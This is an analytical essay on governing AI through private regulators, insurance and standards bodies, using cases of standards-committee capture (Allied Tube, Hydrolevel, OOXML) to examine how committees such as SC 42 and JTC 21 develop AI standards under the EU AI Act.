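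Scholl objects that rating agencies also had government recognition, but leniency still made commercial sense for them because any penalty would come years later and would not threaten their survival. Supporters reply that the government could withdraw a careless regulator's licence. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a summary of the case for such a market, predicts a "race to the top" in which companies compete to prove that they are safe. Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic also propose letting private regulators penalise AI companies without having to drop them as customers.

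The threat to withdraw a licence works only if the government can identify a bad regulator in time. A lenient regulator that raised the chance of a disaster from 1% to 5% a year would still have a 77% chance of going five years without one. Governments would have to recheck the regulators' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, because disasters would be too rare to show which regulators were lenient.

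Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version, which he calls private governance. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The danger is that developers would choose the body with the easiest terms. To counter this, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid careless bodies. But if most large developers used the same one, the government might hesitate to revoke its licence.

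Ball has cited FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, as a successful example of private standard-setting. But FINRA is close to a monopoly, so its success is poor evidence for a competitive market. When asked for a better example, he suggested the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. Each company there must hire an adviser, which checks that the company follows the rules and reports breaches to the exchange. The advisers compete, but they all apply the exchange's rules. This is a good precedent for competing auditors, but neither example involves competing standards.

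The essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI proposes replacing verifiers chosen by developers with mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims. But many insurers don't want to cover AI risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state officials have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, while possible claims run into billions. A law that required far more cover than insurers would sell could amount to a ban. If it required only what they sell now, insurers would have little reason to prevent the largest losses.

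One reply is that insurers could eventually do more for safety than AI companies would do on their own. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares AI insurers to fire insurers. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for it, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents. CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes licensing independent verifiers to help insurers judge the risks, and having the federal government cover catastrophic losses. Federal cover could bring insurers back into the market, but it would also weaken their incentive to prevent catastrophes.

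The fire insurance argument is strongest when one insurer covers most of the street, so mandatory insurance for AI companies might also work best in a concentrated market. A dominant insurer could then decide which safety tests those companies had to pass, much as the fire insurers' association once did through Underwriters Laboratories. It would at least have to pay claims, up to its policy limits, when its tests missed something.

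## How standards committees are captured, and the rules against it

Somebody has to write a public standard before several auditors can apply it, and the usual candidate is an open standards body such as ISO or ASME. A company that wants to weaken AIUC-1 has to persuade its owner, AIUC, while a company that wants to weaken a committee's standard needs votes and may be able to recruit the voters. Open bodies resist capture better than a single owner in one important respect, because they have rules that the losing side can invoke, sometimes before an outside panel. But companies have turned committees against their rivals while obeying most of those rules.

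### What counts as capture

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keep out new competitors. He thought an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. If a rule costs each of 10 million customers $1 and earns five companies $2 million each, the companies gain as much as the customers lose. But each company would willingly spend $200,000 to get the rule, while hardly any customer would give up an afternoon to stop it. Mueller and Yoo trace the theory of regulatory capture to Stigler's article, although he did not use that name.

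Stigler's theory explains why capture happens, but it makes it easy to suspect capture whenever a company likes a rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). By their definition, capture occurs when an industry intentionally acts to shift regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward its own. An investigator therefore has to show what the public interest required, how the rule departed from it, and what the industry did to cause this. They call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation, and "weak" if the regulation still does some good.

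The test needs care with standards committees, because companies sit on them openly. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that people with a personal interest can contribute ethically if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and acts in good faith. A company's presence on a committee is therefore poor evidence of capture.

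Suppose a committee is considering a rule that a person must approve every payment above $1,000 that an AI agent makes, and the software companies on the committee oppose it. Their opposition could have several explanations, and we would need different evidence to confirm each one.

| Explanation | What the companies do | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Show that staff approve nearly every request without reading it | Independent engineers find the same |
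| Lobbying | Argue openly that the rule costs too much | Members hear the other side and remain free to refuse |
| Honest influence | Win a limit of $5,000, which suits them | Losses stay low, or the savings outweigh them |
| Capture | Remove the rule by recruiting voters or hiding test results | Losses rise, records show what the companies did, and the pattern recurs |

A captured standard can also be too strict, if established companies use it to raise their rivals' costs.

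### Steel companies pack a meeting

The National Fire Protection Association, whose members include manufacturers, insurers, firefighters and officials, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed builders to run electrical wiring through steel conduit (tubing), and a manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed that the code allow its product too. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

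The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and their sales agents to fill the meeting with new members whose only job was to vote against the plastic proposal. They recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied, and spent more than $100,000 on memberships, registration and attendance, according to a case brief of the same title. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, it would have won by 390 to 164.

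The plastic manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which held that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. The manufacturer then sued under the antitrust laws. Lumbard, the appeals judge in the case, records that a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The trial judge overturned the verdict because companies are generally immune from antitrust claims when they lobby a government. The appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two.

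The U.S. Supreme Court held that the association was not a legislature, even though legislatures routinely adopted its code. The steel companies also could not defend themselves by showing that they had followed the association's rules, because a private body's rules may not do enough to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result. The companies were free to argue against plastic, but they risked liability when they packed the meeting with people who shared their interest in excluding it.

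Plastic conduit may have been unsafe. Critics feared it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, so the meeting might have had good reason to reject it even without the recruits. The recruitment shows the steel companies intended to control the vote, but proving capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense would also take evidence that excluding plastic was bad for the public.

### A chairman answers his own letter

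Hydrolevel lost customers because of one letter that no committee had voted on. The company made a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated that market for decades, but in early 1971 one of its customers, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel's device, which, unlike McDonnell & Miller's, included a time delay.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code. The Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, sets out what he did:

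1. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer.
2. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president signed the letter and sent it to ASME.
3. An ASME employee followed the normal routine and passed it to Hardin.
4. Hardin wrote the reply himself. He could do so without consulting the subcommittee because he treated it as "unofficial".
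5. The employee sent the reply on ASME's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the reply from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. The subcommittee confirmed part of the reply. James, who had by then become its chairman, reported this to the main committee, which also stood by the reply. His part in drafting the question became public only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

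Hydrolevel sued ASME, along with McDonnell & Miller's parent company and the insurance company that employed Hardin. The two companies settled for $725,000 and $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The court ordered it to pay more than $7 million, but an appeals court found the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation. Before the trial, Hydrolevel had sold everything, except its lawsuit, for scrap value.

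In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority replied that customers believed the letter because it carried ASME's reputation. It added that a body liable only for what it had approved would have a reason to avoid finding out what was done in its name. The dissenters thought the result unfair to a nonprofit that received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about its boiler code alone.

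The threat of liability changed how ASME behaved. ASME began to publish all written questions about its codes along with its answers, and it corrected some answers after reviewing them for publication. A competitor can now read a damaging interpretation itself instead of hearing about it from a lost customer.

By Carpenter and Moss's definition, James and Hardin abused their positions but did not capture ASME, because one dishonest letter is not a consistent shift in its rules. The letter still harmed Hydrolevel. The distinction matters for AI standards because broad requirements such as "appropriate human oversight" leave much to interpretation, and whoever answers questions about them can favour one product without changing the standard.

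### Microsoft's partners join national committees

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format behind Microsoft Word's .docx documents. Some governments had begun to prefer open formats, and ISO approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006. Microsoft took OOXML to Ecma, an industry standards body, which submitted it to ISO and IEC for a fast-track ballot in 2007.

Each country has one vote in such a ballot. A national standards body casts it, usually on the advice of its committee of companies and experts. A company can therefore influence an international decision by getting its allies onto small national committees, where a few newcomers may decide a country's vote.

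Sweden provides the clearest evidence that this happened. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted in favour of OOXML in August 2007. A Microsoft employee had emailed partners to suggest that they join and vote yes, and had offered them marketing support. Microsoft called the offer one employee's mistake and said it had quickly retracted it. The Swedish institute cancelled the vote because one company had voted more than once, not because of the late recruits, and Sweden abstained.

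Around the same time, nearly a dozen countries upgraded their membership of the joint ISO and IEC committee, which gave their votes more weight, and most of them voted yes. The format still failed, because it needed support from two-thirds of the participating countries and no more than a quarter of all votes against. ISO announced that 53% of participating countries were in favour and 26% of all votes were against.

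National bodies had also sent in about 3,500 comments on a text of more than 6,000 pages. Ecma grouped them and proposed roughly 1,000 responses. Delegates had five days in Geneva in February 2008 to consider the responses, and settled most of them in a written vote without discussing each one. Countries could then change their votes, and this time the format passed, with 75% in favour and 14% against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. ISO and IEC rejected the appeals in August and published the standard in November.

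The Swedish email is good evidence of an attempt to pack one committee, but the final result is much weaker evidence that Microsoft captured ISO. Some countries changed their votes after Ecma agreed to revise the text, and IBM and other supporters of OpenDocument had campaigned hard on the other side. The Geneva meeting is more worrying, because even independent delegates could not have checked 1,000 responses in five days.

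### What the rules would have stopped

Standards bodies have written rules against this kind of behaviour. To get ANSI's approval for a standard, an American developer must meet the *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025), which remain in force unchanged (ANSI, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-119* (2016) defines the consensus bodies whose standards federal agencies should prefer. In 2000, a World Trade Organization (WTO) committee agreed on six principles for international standards, which Weiss (2016) lists as openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

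| Rule | What it requires | How it would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | ANSI bars undue financial barriers and compulsory membership of an organisation | Lets in critics, but also Microsoft's partners |
| Balance | ANSI's usual limit for any one interest is a third of a committee on safety standards, and less than a majority on others | Could have capped the steel companies' votes |
| No dominance | ANSI forbids anyone to use superior leverage, strength or representation to shut out other views | Could have covered James and Hardin, if someone had known to complain |
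| Consensus | OMB asks for general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity | Stops a bare majority from adopting a standard, but makes blocking one easier |
| Public comment | ANSI requires a written answer, with reasons, to each objection | Would have made it harder to deal with OOXML comments in bulk |
| Appeal | OMB requires impartial handling of procedural appeals | Can undo an unfair process, but not a bad requirement |

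Standards bodies need both openness and balance. The electrical code's annual meeting was open, which let the steel companies bring in 230 recruits. ANSI's one-third limit would have reduced their share of the votes if the companies and their recruits had been classed as a single interest. But a committee might put all conduit manufacturers, steel and plastic, in one category and count the steel companies' sales agents as distributors. Each category could then stay within its limit while the steel side kept most of its votes.

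ANSI also requires a standards developer that votes at meetings to let absent committee members vote before or after the meeting. That rule would have hindered the steel companies more, because their plan depended on outnumbering those who attended one meeting.

A consensus rule would have helped them. As an example of consensus, ANSI suggests that at least two-thirds of those voting should approve. Without the recruits, the plastic proposal had 390 votes in favour and 164 against, or 70%, so it would have passed. With *x* recruits voting no, it would have failed once

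390 / (554 + *x*) < 2/3, or *x* > 31.

The steel companies could therefore have blocked plastic with 32 recruits under the higher threshold, whereas they needed 226 to tie under the simple majority that applied. A high threshold helps protect the public when a company wants to add a bad requirement, but it also makes it easier for a company to block changes to a standard that already suits it.

The voting rules would not have stopped Hardin's letter, because ANSI's requirements apply when a developer approves, revises, reaffirms or withdraws a standard, not when it answers a question about one. A simple rule barring officials from answering questions that came from their own company, or that they had helped to write, would have been more useful.

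The WTO principles are the weakest protection in a case like OOXML. They have no separate rule on appeals or on balance between industry and other interests, and their openness principle is mainly about giving every member country a fair chance to take part. ISO could satisfy that principle by inviting Sweden to vote, regardless of who had joined the Swedish committee the week before.

### A complaint about dominance in 2026

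A dispute over the training of handwriting experts shows how the American rules work today. Andrew Sulner, a forensic document examiner, objected to a training standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. He said examiners who had trained full-time dominated the committee and had removed a part-time route into the profession to suit themselves.

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (2026) replied that its largest interest category held only seven of the committee's 25 votes, or 28%. It also denied that the standard ruled out part-time training. The categories included academics, producers, and government and non-government users. The academy did not ask applicants how they had trained, so its figures could not show whether the committee was balanced on the question that divided Sulner and his opponents. Two of the academy's own appeal panels had nevertheless accepted its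 position.

In August, ANSI (2026) reversed its approval of the standard. Sulner and six others had complained in writing about dominance in January 2024, and the academy could not show that it had investigated. ANSI's rules required the academy to check for dominance only if someone complained in writing. The panel said that one interest can dominate a committee even when its membership is numerically balanced, but did not decide whether this had happened. It also said that its earlier approval of the academy's general categories did not make them suitable for every standard.

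Sulner wanted the part-time route back, but the panel had no power over the technical content. The academy can resubmit the same text once it has investigated his complaint. Anderson (2026), chairman of the academy's standards board, said in *ASB* that it would review whether the committee was balanced and whether anyone dominated it, and would reassess its procedures more broadly.

After more than two and a half years, Sulner had won only an investigation. A critic of AIUC-1 could expect less, since no outside body can overrule AIUC. The six members of ANSI's panel ruled against the developer even though they all came from other standards developers, including ASME and UL's standards affiliate, and might have sympathised with it.

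### Winning without breaking a rule

A well-funded group could follow all these rules and still get the standard it wants. For example, a committee of 25 writing a safety standard for AI agents might have eight software companies, nine business users and eight academics or charities. The users hold more than a third of the seats, so the committee splits them into two groups, one of five large companies and one of four small ones. Adopting a standard takes two-thirds of the votes, or 17 if everyone votes.

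The software companies write the first draft and pay for the tests behind it. They persuade the five large users, which are also their biggest customers, and four academics who find the tests convincing. With the companies' own eight votes, that makes 17, enough to pass the standard. The companies answer each objection in writing, with reasons, and an appeal panel finds nothing wrong with the procedure. To block a strict standard instead, they need only one ally, because nine votes against leave 16 in favour, one too few to pass it.

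This is not necessarily capture, since the draft may be the best available and the academics may have good reasons to support it. But the minutes would look much the same if the companies had paid only for tests their products were likely to pass. ANSI requires members to disclose funding that could affect how the committee classifies them. That rule would help if the companies also paid the academics, but it would not reveal which tests the companies had decided not to run.

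Money also determines who can keep up with the work. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied international standard-setting in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), partly through surveys of American and European companies. Drawing on the book, Mueller and Yoo note that large companies often employ full-time standards specialists, who can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own. If following one committee properly takes half of an engineer's time and costs $100,000 a year, a company can follow ten committees for $1 million, while a charity with $50,000 to spare cannot follow even one, although both have the same formal right to attend. Public-interest groups face the same difficulty on the European committees that write AI standards.

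Büthe and Mattli also found that influence depends on organisation as well as wealth. European companies tended to have more influence in ISO and IEC than American ones, because European countries usually have one central standards body that passes on information early and presents a single national position, while American standard-setting is split among hundreds of competing organisations. A rich company that hears about a proposal late may find that others have already settled the main choices, and a consumer group that sees only the final draft is in an even worse position.

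OMB recognises part of this problem. Its circular directs agencies choosing a standard to consider whether fees or the methods of participation kept out small companies, public-interest groups or the general public. An agency could therefore give less weight to a standard if no consumer group could afford to attend the committee's meetings, even if the committee met every formal requirement.

### Designing a committee that is harder to capture

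Mueller and Yoo accept that companies can use their knowledge and money to steer a committee, but they argue that good institutional design can manage the danger. They also point out that governments have the same problem, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes a regulator would be independent, but it doesn't show that a standards committee would be less captured than the agency.

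They also think companies will often limit each other's influence. Chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build products on other people's models want different things from an AI standard. A cloud provider might welcome a requirement to keep detailed logs because it sells storage, while a small developer would resist the cost. But all of them might oppose a rule that made them pay for independent tests, and then their other disagreements would not protect the public.

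They suggest several remedies, including financial support for groups that cannot afford to take part, clear rules on conflicts of interest, and fair representation in leadership positions. Money for experts would help most with the problem Büthe and Mattli describe. Conflict-of-interest rules would deal more directly with a case like Hydrolevel's, where both subcommittee leaders were working for one side.

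Their most ambitious suggestion is to require consensus within each group of participants. In their example, civil society groups make up 15% of a committee's members. If most of those groups object and virtually everyone else agrees, the committee can still declare a consensus once it has made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Requiring consensus within each group would prevent this. They cite ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, as proof that an organisation with an elaborate balance of interests can work, although they acknowledge frequent complaints that domain-name companies have too much influence there.

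A separate consensus requirement would have prevented a weak standard from passing with the 17 votes in the example over the charities' objections. It would also have let the eight software companies block a strict standard on their own, when before they needed an ally. A committee could try to avoid this by requiring every group's agreement to weaken a safety requirement but only a two-thirds vote to add one. But the steel companies also presented their case against plastic conduit as a matter of safety, and a rule that made safety requirements easier to add would have made it easier to add one that plastic could not meet.

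## How AI standards bodies apply these rules

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. The first one gained legal force 41 months later, in October 2026. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, but without anything comparable to the public comment, national voting and Commission check that the European standard had to go through. Those safeguards justify the wait only if they stop large companies from controlling the result.

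### Five bodies and their rules

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21, a joint CEN and CENELEC committee, is writing standards for the AI Act. IEEE, an international association of engineers, has published several standards on AI ethics. NIST writes voluntary guidance for the American government. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, runs benchmarks, including one that grades chatbots on how often they give dangerous answers.

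| Body | Who may join, and the cost | Who decides | Approval | What outsiders can see | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Experts chosen by national standards bodies, whose fees vary | Countries, with one vote each | Two-thirds of participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Drafts during the enquiry, and a final text for sale | Open to national bodies |
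| JTC 21 | The same, plus publicly funded interest groups | Countries, with population also counted | 55% of the countries voting, with 65% of their combined population | Drafts during the enquiry, but not minutes or lists of members | Open to national bodies |
| IEEE | Anyone, in most working groups; voters in the final ballot pay for membership or a ballot fee | Individuals, or companies in some groups | 75% of ballots returned, and 75% of votes in favour | Drafts during public review; some AI ethics standards are free | Heard within IEEE |
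| NIST | Anyone can comment for free | The agency | No vote | Drafts and final texts, for free | No appeal to an outside standards panel |
| MLCommons | Companies pay dues, while academics can take part for free | Working groups | Consensus where possible | Methods and sample prompts, but not the official test set | Heard within the consortium |

A British charity that dislikes a draft from SC 42 has no vote or appeal of its own, so it has to persuade BSI. At IEEE, one of the charity's engineers could vote directly. Direct voting is better for independent experts, but it could also help a company willing to pay for recruits, as the steel companies were in 1980. IEEE therefore needs its balance rules more than a body where countries vote does.

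MLCommons hides its official prompts for the same reason AIUC has to hide its attack scenarios. But MLCommons' members compete with one another, so they have some reason to object to a test that favours one of them.

### How ISO and IEC adopt a standard

ISO/IEC 42001 took the route that ISO and IEC lay down in their joint directives:

1. **Proposal.** Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the project. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five must also promise to supply experts.
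2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text. Its members speak as individual experts, not for their countries.
3. **Committee draft.** Countries send comments, and the committee's leaders judge whether it has reached consensus. If they are in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle it.
4. **Enquiry.** National bodies have 12 weeks to collect comments and vote.
5. **Final vote.** National bodies have another eight weeks to vote yes or no. ISO and IEC can skip this stage if the draft passed the enquiry and needs no technical changes.
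6. **Publication.** ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023.

The enquiry and the final vote have the same two thresholds, and the limit on negative votes is usually the harder one to meet. If 32 participating countries vote and none abstain, the two-thirds threshold requires 22 votes in favour. But the draft also fails if more than eight countries vote against it, so it needs 24. A company therefore has to win over nine national committees to block a strict requirement, but 24 to add a weak one.

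A company can gain more influence when its employees lead the committees or edit the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Group leaders judge when the experts have reached consensus. The investigation also found listed editors for seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of those editors worked for companies.

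### How a European standard gained legal force

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete the European standardisation process. It sets out how developers of high-risk AI systems should organise and document their quality controls. The European Commission could request the standard but could not write it. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials had registered as observers in the standards committee JTC 21, where they explain the law and comment on drafts but cannot vote.

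Work on quality management began with a fight over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of the European text. But ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The Act also covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas the international standard covers risks to the organisation. Under that standard, the maker of a hiring tool could weigh the harm to rejected applicants against its own expected profit.

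The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from the international standard where European law required it. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act.

Some of the world's largest companies wanted a particular result from JTC 21 and did not get it, which is some of the best evidence on whether the committee has been captured. Their numbers and their editor gave them influence, but the Commission could refuse to recognise a standard that used the wrong idea of risk, so a company that wanted the legal benefit had a reason to compromise.

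The draft's next step was a public enquiry, which CEN and CENELEC were about to launch in October 2025. National bodies collect the comments and vote. CEN reports that 31 of them, or 91%, have an online platform for commenting on drafts, so outsiders can object without a seat on the committee.

CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July 2026. The Commission assesses each standard against a checklist, checking, for example, whether the requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether different people could repeat the tests. In February 2025, about a dozen officials practised by reviewing all the AI Act drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail.

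The European Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that developers that follow the standard are now presumed to comply only with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system.

### Who sits on JTC 21

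JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory put one together. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others named as members in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
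| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the known members, so business had a majority, but a few technology giants did not. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one, which comes to about a tenth of the people on it. Most of the corporate members worked for European companies.

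The list was also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) later put it at more than 300. If there were 300, the study missed 157, and corporations and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 26% (78 experts) to 78% (235 experts). The true share was probably far from both extremes, but people who promote their committee work on LinkedIn may well differ from those who don't. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias, and several of its sources thought the list looked accurate.

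JTC 21's survey seems to contradict the study. The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission says the results show that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right, because the study counted consultants as corporate and the survey may have counted them as independent. If all 24 consultants on the campaigners' list described themselves as independent, the corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%. The survey results are behind a login, so the public cannot check how many people answered or how they classified themselves.

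Counting affiliations is also a poor way to measure influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert saw people from seven countries support the same view in a meeting, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". A company with offices across Europe can join the national body in each country and hire consultants where it has no office. The consultants don't have to say publicly who is paying them.

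These national committees decide how each country votes. Civil society groups held about 4% of the seats on the French AI committee and two of 89 on the British one. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. So public-interest groups may well be better represented among the experts who draft the standards than among the people who decide whether to adopt them. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the agreed national position but can influence how the committee reaches it.

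The Commission defended the strong presence of industry as a "functional feature" of technical standards. Companies know how the products work and will have to apply the rules, which is a good reason to include them but a weaker reason to keep their names private. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules on balance, conflicts of interest and transparency like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI developers and their expertise. But a public list of employers and clients would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

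### What the public can find out

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that the public should know who writes harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that publishing working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

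The Court of Justice has ruled in favour of access to finished harmonised standards but has not decided whether the public can demand minutes, agendas or lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

The 16-month complaint ended on 25 November, when the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry without finding maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more open.

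Secrecy may make an engineer more willing to admit that a test does not work, or to disagree with an employer, because nobody will quote the remark. Publishing members' affiliations would keep most of that protection and show whether seven supporters of a proposal all worked for one company. AIUC's public history of changes has a similar gap.

### Funded seats without votes

European law does more than most systems to include people who cannot afford to take part. Regulation 1025/2012 gives four kinds of interest group a place in European standards work, and the EU helps pay for their participation. The amounts below are annual averages for work on all standards, of which AI is a small part.

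| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

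The money has given its recipients real influence over the drafting. A representative of small companies leads the group that produced EN 18286, and an ETUC official told Corporate Europe Observatory that following the meetings and collecting members' views was a full-time job. But if it costs €100,000 a year to follow one committee properly, the trade unions' whole grant would cover fewer than four of the hundreds of committees at CEN and CENELEC.

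None of the four can vote on adoption. They can persuade the experts to improve a draft, but if the national bodies prefer a weaker one, the four can only object. Mueller and Yoo's proposal to require consensus within each group of participants would change that.

Their seats also do not automatically extend to ISO and IEC. JTC 21's progress chart showed that more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. A consumer group that joins only the European debate may therefore find that companies have already settled the main definitions in SC 42. Following both committees would require roughly twice the staff.

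Some academics think better funding would not be enough. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a two-track proposal. Existing bodies would keep the work they do well, such as making products work together and setting minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over the drafting of standards that support digital laws.

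This would make an elected parliament's agents more responsible for questions such as how much bias a hiring tool may have. Industry would still have influence, because the Commission would need technical advice and companies would lobby it. The Commission could also have the awkward job of assessing standards whose drafting it had led.

### What the delays cost

The AI standards were due by August 2025, but that April CEN and CENELEC said the work would continue into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). A presentation held by the Council of the EU attributes the delay to several causes: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Openness therefore caused part of the delay, because a committee that welcomes newcomers has to teach them the procedure.

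CEN and CENELEC responded by temporarily making the process less open. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Two weeks later they adopted emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also skip the usual formal vote and publish a draft that had passed the enquiry.

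Under the new procedure, the committee will address enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a draft on accuracy passes, but a consumer group points out that its speech recognition test leaves out people with strong accents. Normally, the committee could fix the test before the final vote. Now it could publish the flawed test first, and the Commission would have to notice the problem before giving the standard legal effect.

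Several of the key people involved opposed the change, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry was still open to everyone. Those are real safeguards, but small drafting groups favour people who were already active, who tend to have an employer paying for their time.

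The standards were still too late for the law's original deadline. Most obligations for high-risk AI systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published nine days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* says the amendment's stated reasons include the late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

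The maker of a hiring tool therefore got another 16 months before it had to meet the Act's requirements. This delay did not require anyone to capture the content of a standard. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 because they preferred to work through ISO. The evidence is thin, since inexperienced members and a hard subject could also explain the delay. But any company that expects a law to be postponed until its standards are ready has a reason to prolong the debate over them.

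The Commission could have threatened to write common specifications itself. In February 2026 it said it was not planning to, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It wanted to keep the expertise and consensus that a committee provides. That may have been sensible, but the threat of common specifications will not hurry anyone if companies expect the Commission to postpone the law instead.

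By early December 2026, Europe had one cited AI Act standard, and CEN and CENELEC had set an end-of-year target for the others. On 6 October the Commission proposed a new regulation for all European standards, which would cut average development time from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The proposal would also make the process more transparent, make some standards free to read and allow more use of alternative specifications. Parliament and the member states still have to consider it.

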